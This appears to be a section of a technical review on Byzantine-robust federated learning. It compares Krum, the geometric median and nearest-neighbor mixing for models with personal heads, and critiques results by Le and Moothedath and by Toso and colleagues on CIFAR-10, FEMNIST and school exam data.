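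### Measurements on heterogeneous data

*Byzantine robust federated learning for heterogeneous brain MRI using multisignal gradient fingerprinting* (Karami, Kebriaei and colleagues, 2026) tested RFA on brain scans with four severity levels of Alzheimer's disease. Ten clients trained one common model for 25 rounds on strongly skewed data (0.1 on the scale used earlier), and three of them multiplied their updates by 10. RFA reached 64.32% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 1.40 over three runs.

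This result isn't evidence that the median helped, because the plain mean reached 64.30% on the same data when the attackers multiplied their updates by 20. The mean also reached 63.57% when 30% of clients added noise with a standard deviation of 15. If the noise had been added directly to the parameters, each entry of the mean would have been off by about $15\sqrt3/10=2.6$, far more than a typical weight, and the model should have been useless. The noise was probably much weaker when it reached the model, perhaps because a small learning rate scaled it down. Karami and colleagues acknowledge that the methods barely differ in accuracy in these runs.

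Cambus and colleagues divided skewed data among ten clients, one of them malicious, and reached more than 78% accuracy in every setting with their box algorithm. They report that when attackers reversed the sign of their gradients, rules based on the geometric median held up better than rules based on the mean. This is a mild test, since only one client in ten was malicious. When Jiang and colleagues tested attacks with random labels, the geometric median was hardly better than the mean. None of these comparisons used personal heads.

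## The direct comparison on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST

Le and Moothedath tested Krum and the geometric median for aggregating the shared layers of models with personal heads, using the same data and the same kind of attack for both. Their method, BR-MTRL, is FedRep with one of these rules in place of the mean.

### How they trained

The network is AlexNet. Five convolutional blocks and a linear layer form $\phi$, and one more linear layer is the head. In each round, the server samples 20% of the clients, and each trains its head for ten epochs and then $\phi$ for one. Training starts from random parameters and lasts 100 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 200 on FEMNIST. The only attack is the Gaussian noise described earlier.

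Le and Moothedath ran the method on Amazon's cloud, first with all clients on one machine and then with one machine per client, which made a round 4.6 times faster. The times they label as milliseconds are probably seconds, because no two-processor machine could train such a network for eleven epochs in 15 milliseconds.

### Results

The table gives test accuracies in per cent, averaged over all clients, including the malicious ones. Including them matters little here because they train normally and falsify only what they send. Figures marked "about" are rounded.

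| Method | CIFAR-10: 100 clients, 2 classes each, 20 malicious | CIFAR-10: 100 clients, 5 classes each, 20 malicious | CIFAR-10: 1,000 clients, 2 classes each, 100 malicious | FEMNIST: 150 clients, 3 classes each, 50 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRep, no attack | 87.70 | 80.17 | 80.79 | 76.63 |
| FedRep, attacked | 52.08 | 32.69 | 58.17 | 35.25 |
| BR-MTRL, geometric median | 72.94 | 58.55 | 75.92 | 55.28 |
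| BR-MTRL, Krum | 80.25 | about 62 | about 73 | about 54 |
| FedPer, no attack | 90.81 | 82.29 | 79.23 | 76.82 |
| FedPer, attacked | 52.72 | 31.11 | 57.26 | 35.21 |
| FedPer, geometric median | 72.37 | 50.08 | 63.03 | 52.47 |
| FedAvg, no attack | 40.08 | 62.62 | 36.66 | 50.42 |
| FedAvg, attacked | 13.44 | 16.45 | 22.33 | 17.80 |
| FedAvg, geometric median | 36.38 | 41.77 | 31.84 | 38.43 |

Both rules help in all four settings, but neither is always better. With 100 clients, Krum leads by 7 points with two classes and about 3 points with five. The geometric median leads by about 3 points with 1,000 clients and about 1 point on FEMNIST.

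The attack does more damage in some settings than in others, so it helps to ask what share of the lost accuracy each rule recovers:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with the rule}-\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy without attack}-\text{accuracy under attack}} .$$

For Krum in the first column, this is $(80.25-52.08)/(87.70-52.08)=28.17/35.62$, or 79%.

| Share of lost accuracy recovered | 100 clients, 2 classes | 100 clients, 5 classes | 1,000 clients, 2 classes | FEMNIST |
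|---|---|---|---|---|
| BR-MTRL, Krum | 79% | 61% | 65% | 45% |
| BR-MTRL, geometric median | 59% | 54% | 78% | 48% |
| FedPer, geometric median | 52% | 37% | 26% | 41% |
| FedAvg, geometric median | 86% | 55% | 66% | 63% |

These shares are more useful for comparing Krum with the median, which both start from the same two FedRep figures, than for comparing training methods. FedAvg recovers 86% in the first column but still ends at 36% accuracy, because it had only 27 points to recover.

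The figure of 87.70 for FedRep without an attack matches, to the second decimal, the one Collins and colleagues published for the same division of the data. They used a different network, less momentum and half the participation rate, and their other three FedRep figures differ from Le and Moothedath's by 2 to 4.5 points. The match may be a coincidence, or Le and Moothedath may have taken the number from the earlier paper. If FedRep had really reached FedPer's 90.81 in Le and Moothedath's set-up, Krum would still be ahead, with a share of 73% against the median's 54%.

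### Attack damage and the cost of the rule

With 100 clients holding two classes each, FedRep's accuracy under attack is only 2 points above the 50% expected from guessing, so the noise must have made the shared layers nearly useless. Noise that strong is easy to detect by distance, so Krum would have picked an honest client's copy of those layers in practically every round.

If so, the attack hardly affected Krum. Its remaining 7-point gap to FedRep would come from taking each round's $\phi$ from a single client, and would be about as large without attackers. Le and Moothedath report no run of BR-MTRL without attackers for either rule, so the recovered shares combine the harm a rule fails to prevent with the accuracy lost by using the rule itself.

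Outdated heads may also lower some of these figures. The server samples only a fifth of the clients each round, so after the last round, four in five clients have a head fitted to an earlier $\phi$, on average about five rounds before. This is mostly harmless if $\phi$ has nearly stopped changing, but if noise keeps shifting $\phi$, the old heads no longer fit it, and accuracy falls even where the features are still good. Clients could avoid this by refitting their heads before the test.

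### New clients

The ten new clients described in the first section avoid the problem of old heads because they spent ten epochs fitting their heads to the final $\phi$. They did better when the server had used the geometric median than when it had averaged the attacked copies. Le and Moothedath show these results only as curves.

Le and Moothedath also had the new clients train complete models alone, and these did poorly. This is weak evidence about collaboration if the clients also had only ten epochs to train the whole network. In the experiments of Collins and colleagues, clients who trained alone for much longer were more accurate in all four settings than BR-MTRL was under attack with either rule. On FEMNIST, for instance, they reached 60.86%. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but a client in Le and Moothedath's experiments might have done better by training alone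 for longer.

### The explanations that Le and Moothedath give

Le and Moothedath report that accuracy fell by 21.61 percentage points when the number of classes per client rose from two to five, which they attribute to malicious clients being able to harm more classes. That figure is for FedPer under attack, which fell from 52.72% to 31.11%. BR-MTRL with the median fell by 14.39 points.

A simpler explanation for the drop is that random guessing gives about 50% accuracy with two classes and only 20% with five. Under attack, FedRep scores 2 points above guessing with two classes and 13 points above it with five, so by this measure the five-class clients kept more of what they had learned.

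Their explanation for why BR-MTRL beats FedPer with the geometric median is more plausible. A FedPer client updates $\phi$ in every local step, which they say makes FedPer more susceptible to malicious clients. But without a defense, FedPer and FedRep under attack are within 1.6 points of each other in every setting. A difference appears only when the server uses the median, ranging from 0.6 points in the first column to 12.9 in the third.

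The number of epochs could explain this. Le and Moothedath say that FedPer updates both parts of the model the same number of times. If FedPer clients trained both parts for as long as BR-MTRL clients train their heads, they changed $\phi$ for ten epochs per round instead of one. The honest clients' copies of $\phi$ would then lie further apart, and the estimated shift of the median is proportional to that spread. In that case, BR-MTRL's advantage comes from changing $\phi$ less per round, and FedPer could gain the same advantage by using fewer local epochs.

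### Does a smaller malicious share help?

Le and Moothedath also conclude that accuracy improves when a smaller share of the clients is malicious. They compare the two-class settings with 100 clients (20% malicious) and 1,000 clients (10% malicious). With 1,000 clients, attacked FedRep is 6 points more accurate, and BR-MTRL with the median is 3 points more accurate.

But the number of clients also grew tenfold. The noise shifts the mean in proportion to $\sqrt f/n$, where $n$ is the number of clients in the round and $f$ is the number of those that are malicious. The server samples 20 clients in the first setting, 4 of them malicious on average, and 200 in the second, 20 of them malicious on average. If $\sigma$ and the network are the same, the shift is 4.5 times smaller in the second setting. The tenfold larger sample alone would make it 3.2 times smaller, and halving the malicious share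 accounts for the remaining factor of 1.4.

| Setting | Sampled clients | Malicious among them, on average | Shift of the mean, relative to the first row | Estimated shift of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100 clients | 20 | 4 | 1 | $0.13\,r$ |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 clients | 200 | 20 | 0.22 | $0.02\,r$ |
| FEMNIST, 150 clients | 30 | 10 | 1.05 | $0.16\,r$ |

(As before, $r$ is the distance of an honest copy from the point around which honest copies scatter.)

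By this calculation, FEMNIST with a third of its clients malicious is hardly worse off than CIFAR-10 with a fifth, because the server samples 30 clients instead of 20. The results agree with this as far as one can tell. Under attack, FedRep's accuracy on FEMNIST is 35.25%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three equally common classes, so the attack ruined the shared layers on both datasets. FEMNIST also differs from CIFAR-10 in its images, the number of classes per client and the number of rounds, and none of the four settings varies only the malicious share.

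It is unclear how many FEMNIST clients were malicious. The number is 50 of 150 (33%) in the results table and main text, 20 of 150 (13%) in the caption of the accuracy curves, and 10 of 140 (7%) in the test with new clients. These may be separate runs, but Le and Moothedath do not say so.

Toso and colleagues varied the share of malicious clients in a more controlled way. On FEMNIST, they kept five malicious clients in every round and changed only the number of honest ones. With ten honest clients, a third of the updates were malicious, and accuracy with personal heads stayed near 90%. However, the attackers used Mimic, which sends copies of an honest update, so this doesn't show that accuracy would hold if a third of the clients sent strong noise.

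### Rounds with too many malicious clients

Suppose the server draws 30 of 150 FEMNIST clients, 50 of whom are malicious. The average is 10 malicious clients per round, and the exact probabilities follow from counting the possible samples:

$$P(f=k)=\binom{50}{k}\binom{100}{30-k}\Big/\binom{150}{30}.$$

Krum's condition $n\ge 2f+3$ allows at most 13 malicious clients among 30. The sample contains 14 or more in 6.7% of rounds, and 15 or more, which leaves no honest majority, in 2.7%. On average, a 200-round run would have about 13 rounds that violate Krum's condition, including five or six without an honest majority. The chance that every round in the run has an honest majority is 0.4%.

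Krum's condition fails less often in the other settings. When 20 of the 100 CIFAR-10 clients take part in each round and 20 of the 100 are malicious, it fails in 0.4% of rounds, so about one run in three has at least one such round. When 200 of 1,000 clients take part, it practically never fails.

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, studied how many clients a server must sample to avoid this. Their simplest case is a server that draws one client per round. It succeeds only if it never draws a malicious one, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. For larger samples, let $q$ be the malicious share among all clients and $\alpha$ the share that the rule should tolerate in a round, with $q<\alpha<\frac12$. They prove that the malicious share stays within $\alpha$ in all $T$ rounds with probability at least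 $P$ if the server samples either every client or at least

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\!\big(T/(1-P)\big)}{D(\alpha,q)},\qquad D(\alpha,q)=\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{q}+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-q}.$$

The closer $q$ is to $\alpha$, the smaller $D$ becomes and the more clients the server must draw. For FEMNIST, with $q=\frac13$, $T=200$, $P=0.99$ and $\alpha$ just below one half, the formula gives about 168 clients, more than the 150 available. But the bound is conservative. An exact calculation shows that if the server draws 75 of the 150 clients each round, only about one run in a thousand includes a round without an honest majority.

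A server can't solve the problem by setting Krum's $f$ high enough for the worst round. With 30 clients sampled per round, it would have to assume 19 malicious clients to cover all 200 FEMNIST rounds with 99% probability, and no rule can guarantee anything when 19 of 30 clients may send arbitrary updates. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) makes the general point that a rule using only the current round's messages cannot reliably separate honest from malicious updates when most sampled clients are malicious.

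Independent noise is an exception, because noisy copies are far from one another as well as from the honest ones. Suppose 15 of the 30 sampled clients are malicious, the server assumes $f=10$, and the noise has length $L$, much greater than the distance between honest copies. Krum scores each copy by adding up the squared distances to its 18 nearest neighbors. For an honest copy, these are the 14 other honest copies, which are close by, and 4 noisy ones, so its score is about $4L^2$. For a noisy copy, they are the 15 honest copies at distance $L$ and 3 noisy ones at $\sqrt2\,L$, which gives $21L^2$, so Krum still picks an honest copy.

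The median also shifts little, by an estimated $0.27\,r$, because the pulls of the 15 noisy copies largely cancel. So the bad rounds probably reduce BR-MTRL's accuracy only slightly in these experiments. Attackers who all send the same vector could exploit these rounds, because the 15 identical copies would have the lowest scores. Krum would then select the attackers' vector, and every client would receive it.

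### Which copies, and which f?

All these probabilities assume that the server combines only the copies from the sampled clients. Le and Moothedath do not make clear whether it does. They write that the server waits for the models of all selected clients, but their algorithm applies the rule to $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$, where $n$ is also their symbol for the total number of clients.

One literal reading of the algorithm cannot be right, because training would never progress. If the 80 clients outside the sample returned the $\phi$ they already had, 80 of the 100 copies would be identical. The geometric median would equal that old $\phi$. Krum with $f=20$ would also choose it, since each old copy would have 79 others at distance zero and Krum considers only the nearest 78. The server could instead keep the most recent trained copy from every client. It would then always combine 100 copies, 20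 of them malicious, which would remove the sampling problem, although many copies would be several rounds out of date.

The same ambiguity affects Krum's setting. With 20 sampled copies and $f=4$, the average number of malicious clients in a round, Krum compares each copy with its 14 nearest neighbors. With $f=20$, the total number of malicious clients, the number of neighbors would be $20-20-2=-2$, and the result would depend on how the program handles a negative number. Le and Moothedath do not make clear which value they used. If they used $f=4$, it was too low for any round that sampled five or more malicious clients.

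Toso and colleagues avoided both problems. In each round on CIFAR-10, they sampled 50 honest clients and added exactly five malicious updates, so the $f$ given to Krum was always correct. They divided the data the same way, among 100 clients with two classes each, but averaged accuracy over honest clients only and repeated every run with three random seeds. Before applying Krum, their server replaced each update with the average of the updates nearest to it, a step known as nearest-neighbor mixing. Under the Mimic attack, accuracy was 88.50%, with a standard deviation of 0.59 over the seeds.

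This is about what FedRep reaches without an attack, and 8 points more than BR-MTRL reached with Krum. The mixing step may explain the 8 points, since it makes Krum's output an average of many clients' updates instead of one client's copy. But the difference could also have other causes, since only 9% of the updates were malicious, the attack was different, and the clients sent gradients with momentum instead of trained copies of $\phi$.

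### Why Krum wins with 100 clients

With 100 two-class clients, Krum reaches 80% accuracy and the geometric median 73%, although the estimates for independent noise favor the median in every setting. Those estimates put the median's shift at a fraction of $r$, the typical distance of Krum's choice from the honest centre. The median's result is the more surprising one, because a shift of only an eighth of $r$ should have left its accuracy close to the 87.70% that FedRep reaches without attackers.

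Distance from the centre may be the wrong measure of harm. Krum picks a copy far from the centre, but that copy is a working network that a client has just trained. The median lets through random noise on every parameter, which helps no client, and nothing corrects it in directions where the loss is flat. Personal heads could also adapt to Krum's choice more easily than heads in a common model, because each client refits its own. Still, the noise is only an eighth of $r$, so this alone probably doesn't explain the 15-point gap to clean FedRep.

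The server may also have stopped computing the median too early. Weiszfeld's iteration often starts from the mean, which strong noise moves a long way. In the running example with a million parameters, noise with $\sigma=1$ moves the mean by 100. One step reduces this distance to 13, a second to 1.7 and a third to 0.5. A server that stopped after one step would send out a $\phi$ almost four times as far from the centre as a typical honest copy.

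As long as the noise dominates, each step divides the error by about $(n-f)/\sqrt f$. This factor is 8 with 20 sampled clients and 40 with 200, so stopping early would hurt the median least with 1,000 clients, where it beats Krum. But the median is also slightly ahead on FEMNIST, where the factor is only 6.

Krum's results depend on how much data each client has, because each round of training uses only one client's update. If the 50,000 training images are divided equally, each client has 500 in the settings with 100 clients and 50 in the setting with 1,000. The median draws on all honest clients in the sample, who together hold about 8,000 or 9,000 images, depending on the setting. This could explain why Krum loses its lead with 1,000 clients, but not why it had one with 100.

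It is harder to judge whether the differences in accuracy are due to chance, because Le and Moothedath report no repeated runs. If their accuracies varied as little between runs as those of Toso and colleagues, a lead of 7 points would be real, while the median's lead of about 1 point on FEMNIST could easily be chance. But plain Krum's accuracy probably varies more, because it switches from one client's copy to another's, whereas Toso and colleagues averaged many updates before choosing. Le and Moothedath also don't give $\sigma$, so we can't tell whether the noise was equally strong in the Krum and median runs.

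A few additional runs would resolve much of this. Running both rules without attackers would show how much each one lowers accuracy on its own, and running Weiszfeld's iteration until it converges would ensure that the median was fully computed. If the median's accuracy under attack then came close to that of FedRep without attackers, Krum's lead with 100 clients would be due to how the server computed the median.

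## Differences between honest clients and what personal heads change

Honest clients with different data send different updates, which can make malicious updates hard to spot. Personal heads might reduce these differences, since clients with their own heads only have to agree on the features. Toso and colleagues proved a convergence theorem based on this idea, which relies on a measure of how far attackers can shift an aggregation rule's output.

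### The robustness coefficient

An aggregation rule is *$(f,\kappa)$-robust* if its output $z$ satisfies

$$\|z-\bar u\|^2\ \le\ \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\|u_i-\bar u\|^2$$

for any $n$ updates and any choice of $n-f$ honest ones among them, where $\bar u$ is the mean of the honest updates. In words, the squared error is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. If all honest clients send the same vector, the rule must return exactly that vector, whatever the attackers send. The plain mean isn't robust for any $\kappa$, because one attacker can move it any distance.

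*Fixing by Mixing*, which introduced this definition, also proves that no rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. To see why, suppose 16 of 20 clients send 0, the other four send 1, and $f=4$. If those four are attackers, the honest clients all agree, so the rule must return 0. But if those four are honest clients with unusual data, and four of the clients sending 0 are attackers, the honest mean is 0.25 and the variance is 0.1875. The rule receives the same 20 numbers in both cases, so it still returns 0, and its squared error of 0.0625 is $f/(n-2f)=4/12$ of the variance.

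### The error that more data cannot remove

Suppose, with the same numbers, that the clients train a common model with one parameter $w$, and that client $i$'s loss is $\frac12(w-w_i)^2$, so its gradient is $w-w_i$. Twelve honest clients have $w_i=0$, four have $w_i=1$, and four attackers behave as if theirs were 0. The best common model for the honest clients is $w=0.25$, but a server using a robust rule ends up at 0. Even if every honest client had enough data to know its $w_i$ exactly, the server still could not tell the four unusual clients from attackers.

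The general result uses a number $G^2$ that limits the variance of the honest clients' gradients at every possible model. *Fixing by Mixing* proves that after $T$ steps of gradient descent with an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule, the best model found satisfies

$$\|\nabla F(\hat w)\|^2\ \le\ 4\kappa G^2+\frac{4L\,(F(w^0)-F^*)}{T},$$

where $F$ is the honest clients' average loss, $F^*$ is its lower bound, and $L$ limits how fast its gradient changes. The second term vanishes with more training and the first doesn't. Some such error is unavoidable, because every algorithm has a worst case in which the squared gradient stays at the order of $\frac fn G^2$. A server can lower $\kappa$ with a better rule, but $G$ depends on how much the clients' tasks differ.

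### Krum and the geometric median fall short of the best value

The proven values are

$$\kappa_{\text{Krum}}=6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right),\qquad \kappa_{\text{GM}}=4\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2 .$$

The Krum value applies to a version that counts one more neighbor than the original. Neither value approaches zero as the malicious share shrinks, and this limitation comes from the rules themselves, not only from the proofs. If 50 honest clients send $-1$, 50 send $+1$ and a single attacker also sends $+1$, both rules return $+1$. The honest mean is 0 and the variance is 1, so $\kappa$ is at least 1, whereas the lower limit for 101 clients with one attacker is about 0.01. The trimmed mean does better when attackers are few, with a proven value of $6\,\frac{f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$.

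### Nearest-neighbor mixing

*Fixing by Mixing* proposes a step that the server carries out before applying any of these rules:

1. For each update, the server finds the $n-f$ nearest updates, counting the update itself.
2. It replaces the update with their mean.
3. It applies Krum, the geometric median or another rule to the $n$ mixed updates.

Any two mixed updates share at least $n-2f$ of the $n-f$ original updates combined in each, so they lie closer together than the originals did. The amount of computation grows like $n^2p$, as it does for Krum.

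Mixing reduces the error in the earlier example, which has nine honest clients at 0, seven at 10 and four attackers at 10. Without mixing, Krum and the geometric median both return 10, although the honest mean is 4.4. Mixing replaces each update at 0 with the mean of nine zeros and seven tens, which is 4.4, and each update at 10 with the mean of eleven tens and five zeros, which is 6.9. Both rules then return 6.9, and the squared error falls from 1.3 times the honest variance to a quarter of it.

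Mixing also removes most of the disadvantage of choosing one client, as Krum does. In the running example with strong noise, the 16 nearest copies to any honest copy are the 16 honest ones, so mixing replaces each honest copy with the honest mean, which Krum then returns. Under ALIE, the attackers' shift falls from 1.4 to about 0.35, because the four malicious copies make up only a quarter of each average.

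If a rule has coefficient $\kappa$, then with mixing its coefficient is at most

$$\kappa'=\frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1).$$

When the malicious share is small, this is of the same order as the best possible value, although the constant 8 is large. The table lists the formulas' values for particular numbers of clients.

| Proven limit on $\kappa$ | 1 of 100 malicious | 5 of 55 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
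| Best possible | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Krum | 6.1 | 6.7 | 8 | 12 |
| Geometric median | 4.1 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 16 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.74 | 2.7 | 12 |
| Mixing, then Krum | 0.57 | 6.1 | 18 | 52 |
| Mixing, then geometric median | 0.41 | 4.8 | 16 | 68 |
| Mixing, then trimmed mean | 0.09 | 1.4 | 7.3 | 52 |

Mixing improves the proven limit for Krum and the geometric median only if fewer than about a tenth of the clients are malicious. For the trimmed mean, it makes the limit worse in all four columns. These are upper limits, so mixing may still help when a larger share of clients is malicious, as it did in the example with four attackers among 20 clients.

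Experiments suggest that it does. The table below gives MNIST accuracies for a single shared model trained by 17 clients, four of them malicious, on strongly skewed data. Each figure is the highest accuracy in 800 steps, averaged over five runs. In the Fall of Empires attack, the malicious clients send a scaled reversal of the honest clients' mean.

| Rule | ALIE | Fall of Empires | Flipped labels | Reversed sign | Mimic |
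|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.19 | 10.28 | 12.76 | 51.17 | 86.78 |
| Mixing, then Krum | 78.30 | 70.07 | 93.07 | 82.44 | 97.69 |
| Geometric median | 92.01 | 65.61 | 93.94 | 57.86 | 96.85 |
| Mixing, then geometric median | 81.26 | 75.27 | 94.23 | 86.33 | 97.17 |

Without attackers, the plain mean reached 98.03%. Mixing greatly improves Krum, which had performed no better than guessing under two of the attacks. The geometric median gains much less, and under ALIE it loses 11 points.

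### Reducing the differences themselves

Mixing lowers $\kappa$ but does not change $G$. A server could get around the problem with outside information. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the server compute a trusted direction from a small vetted dataset and adjust every client's update towards it. The clients still share one complete model, and the server needs data that represent all of them.

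Personal heads reduce the differences without such data. In *Partially Personalized Federated Learning* (2023), Mishchenko, Gorbunov and colleagues proved that with the right split into shared and private parameters, some choice of the shared ones lets every client fit its data perfectly. Every honest gradient is then zero, so attackers can't pass off malicious gradients as ordinary differences between clients. Their algorithm also covers training with Byzantine clients, but according to Toso and colleagues, the analysis doesn't establish how many examples the clients need. The 2026 theorem addresses this gap.

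In the method of Toso and colleagues, a round runs as follows. Here $B$ stands for all $p$ parameters of $\phi$.

1. The server sends the current $B$.
2. Each client fits its head to one batch of its data, as well as that batch allows.
3. With this head fixed, the client computes the gradient for $B$ on a second batch and adds it to a running average of its earlier gradients (momentum).
4. The client sends the running average. The server combines these averages with a robust rule and takes one step.

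FedRep clients send a trained copy of $\phi$ instead. The second batch simplifies the theory because it makes errors in fitting the head independent of the noise in the gradient.

### Why honest gradients come to agree

A small linear case shows the mechanism. Let the inputs be two independent numbers with variance 1, and let $\phi$ compute a single feature $b^\top x$, where $b$ has length 1. The true feature is $b^*$, client $i$'s labels are $w_i\,b^{*\top}x$, and $\theta$ is the angle between $b$ and $b^*$. The best head for client $i$ is $w_i\cos\theta$. With that head in place, the gradient of half the squared error with respect to $b$ has length

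$$w_i^2\,\sin\theta\cos\theta,$$

and a step against it turns $b$ towards $b^*$, whichever client computed it.

The gradient no longer depends on the sign of $w_i$, so two clients with weights $+1$ and $-1$, for whom the best common model was zero, now send identical gradients. Clients with weights 1 and 2 send gradients of length 0.43 and 1.73 when the angle between $b$ and $b^*$ is 30°, but only 0.09 and 0.35 when it is 5°. Both gradients are zero when $b$ reaches $b^*$. If these two clients trained a common model, their gradients would differ by exactly 1 however good the model became.

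Toso and colleagues use the same argument for nonlinear representations. Each client's gradient for $B$ is a product of the head, the derivatives of the features and the client's prediction errors, so small errors mean small gradients. A fitted head is close to the true one if $B$ is close to the true parameters $B^*$ and the client has enough data. The variance of the honest gradients is therefore at most a constant times $\|B-B^*\|^2$, plus terms for limited data. As training improves $B$, this bound shrinks, and attackers can distort the aggregate less.

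However, the useful part of the gradient shrinks too. In the linear case, suppose half the honest clients have weight 1 and half have weight 2. Their mean gradient has length $2.5\sin\theta\cos\theta$ and their standard deviation is $1.5\sin\theta\cos\theta$. A robust rule is sure to move $b$ in the right direction only if $\sqrt\kappa\cdot1.5<2.5$, or $\kappa<2.8$. With a larger $\kappa$, the definition allows an output of zero at every angle, so training could stall at any of them.

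The limit gets stricter if clients rely on different features. If they form $k$ equal groups and each group uses a different feature, their gradients change separate parts of $B$, and the same calculation gives $\kappa<1/(k-1)$. For ten features the limit is 0.11, the best value any rule can reach with five malicious clients among 55.

### The bound, term by term

Let $\bar Q_T$ be the squared length of the honest clients' expected gradient for $B$, averaged over $T$ rounds. Up to constants and logarithms, Toso and colleagues prove that with high probability

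$$\bar Q_T\ \lesssim\ \frac{\Delta_0}{\sqrt T}+\kappa\,C\,\frac{p}{\tau(n-f)}+\kappa\,\sigma^2\,\frac{\max(p,\,kq)}{\tau}+\left(\kappa+\kappa^2+\frac{1+\kappa}{n-f}\right)\frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sqrt T}.$$

- $\Delta_0$ measures how far training starts from the solution, and its effect fades with more rounds.
- The second term is the error from learning $p$ shared parameters from limited data. Each client uses $\tau$ examples per batch, and all $n-f$ honest clients contribute. The factor $C$ depends on the size of the features and heads and on the label noise.
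- The third term comes from label noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each client's own data. ($k$ is the number of features and $q$ the number of outputs.) More clients don't reduce it, only more examples per client do.
- The last term comes from computing gradients on random examples, with variance $\sigma_g^2$. It also fades with more rounds.

None of the terms contains $G^2$. With enough rounds and enough data per client, the whole bound goes to zero, whereas the bound for a common model falls only to $4\kappa G^2$. A similar bound holds for the clients' prediction errors.

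However, "enough data" here means a great deal of data. Judging by its layer sizes, the network that Toso and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 has at least 300,000 shared parameters, and each client has 500 training images. Even if a client used all 500 in every batch, $p/\tau$ would be at least 600. With 50 honest clients, the fraction in the second term would still be at least 12. The theorem shows which errors disappear as data grow, but it gives no useful bound on the error for a network of this size.

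### What the theorem assumes

All honest clients share one $\phi$, and if it is too narrow, their gradients differ again. Suppose $\phi$ can compute only one feature, and half the clients need the first input while the other half need the second. When $b$ lies halfway between the two inputs, one group's gradient pulls it towards the first input and the other group's pulls it equally hard towards the second. The mean gradient is zero, but the two groups' gradients still differ, and fitting the heads can't remove that difference.

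Training must also start near $B^*$ and stay there, so the theorem does not cover the early rounds of training from random parameters. Clients must fit their heads exactly and draw fresh data in every round, while real clients reuse the same images. Finally, $\kappa$ must lie below a limit that depends on the problem. Toso and colleagues leave open whether this condition is necessary. In related work on regression with one common model, enough examples could replace it.

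A further condition appears to exclude the networks in the paper's own experiments. The proof requires the gradient to pull $B$ back to $B^*$ from every nearby point. If the weights that produce one feature of the true network are enlarged so that the feature is multiplied by 1.01, each client's fitted head divides its weight for that feature by 1.01, and all predictions stay the same. The gradient is then zero although $B$ differs from $B^*$, which violates the condition. This is possible whenever the last layer of $\phi$ is linear or uses a ReLU, as is usual.

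The problem may be fixable, because the first step of the proof bounds the differences between honest gradients using the clients' prediction errors, which are equally small for all such rescaled networks. As stated, though, the theorem supports the mechanism but does not strictly cover the experiments.

### Accuracy with a common model and with personal heads

Toso and colleagues compared their method with a common model, using the same network, attack and aggregation rule for both. Each round on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST included 50 honest and 5 malicious clients. They divided FEMNIST by writer, so its clients differ in handwriting. A third dataset contains exam scores from 139 London schools. Each school is a client, and each round included 20 honest and 5 malicious clients. Honest clients scaled any update longer than 1 down to length 1.

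The first three rows give accuracies in per cent, and the last two give mean squared errors on standardized scores, where lower is better. All figures are averages over three runs.

| Data and attack | Mixing and Krum: common model | Mixing and Krum: personal heads | Mixing and trimmed mean: common model | Mixing and trimmed mean: personal heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mimic | 46.39 | 88.50 | 47.17 | 88.54 |
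| FEMNIST, ALIE | 72.95 | 91.89 | 73.09 | 92.02 |
| FEMNIST, Mimic | 70.34 | 92.43 | 70.66 | 92.51 |
| School exams, ALIE | 0.761 | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.632 |
| School exams, Mimic | 0.653 | 0.630 | 0.653 | 0.630 |

Under the ALIE attack on CIFAR-10, personal heads raised accuracy by at least 38 points. The theory covers only squared error, but the classification results in the table use the usual cross-entropy loss. Using squared error instead makes little difference to accuracy, which was 87.95% on CIFAR-10 and 93.60% on FEMNIST under the Mimic attack with mixing and Krum.

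### How much of the gain is robustness?

Toso and colleagues attribute the gains to smaller differences between honest updates, but on CIFAR-10, personal heads help just as much without an attack. When Collins and colleagues divided the data the same way and ran no attack, FedRep was 45 points more accurate than FedAvg. Toso and colleagues found a gain of 42 points under the Mimic attack.

Much of this gain comes from giving each personal head an easier task. A client with pictures of cats and trucks can fit a head that chooses only between those two classes, while the common model must choose among ten. An image would also have the same label at every client, so a good enough common model could serve all of them. The common model's low accuracy therefore isn't evidence of an error that training can't remove.

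Separating the two effects would require running the plain mean with personal heads under the same attacks, but Toso and colleagues did not report such a run. They also didn't test Krum without mixing, or the geometric median at all, although their theorem covers both if $\kappa$ is small enough. Krum and the trimmed mean gave almost the same accuracy, so either mixing provides most of the protection or the attacks are too weak to show a difference between the rules.

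The attacks were indeed mild. With Mimic, the attackers copied the first honest client in the sample instead of searching for the most harmful one. In a plain mean of 55 updates, this would raise that client's weight from 2% to 11%, which FedRep might well withstand. With ALIE, they shifted every parameter by 1.5 standard deviations, whereas the formula by Baruch and colleagues gives only 0.2 for five attackers among 55. If honest updates scatter evenly at a distance $S$ from their mean, the larger shift puts the malicious updates $1.8S$ from the honest ones, which are only $1.4S$ from each other. A rule that compares distances can therefore find these updates more easily than the ones ALIE was designed to produce.

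The school data give better evidence that personal heads improve robustness. With Krum, changing the attack from Mimic to ALIE raises the error from 0.653 to 0.761 for a common model, but only from 0.630 to 0.632 with personal heads. If the heads only fitted each school better, they should lower the error by a similar amount under both attacks. Their advantage of 0.023 under Mimic could be chance, since the standard deviations are between 0.02 and 0.03.

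The FEMNIST runs with fewer honest clients, mentioned earlier, support the same conclusion. As the malicious share rose to a third, the common model's accuracy dropped sharply, while accuracy with personal heads barely changed. These runs are the only test with a malicious share above 20%, but they cover just the Mimic attack, whose copied updates still help to train $\phi$.

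## Krum on a shared encoder with four clients

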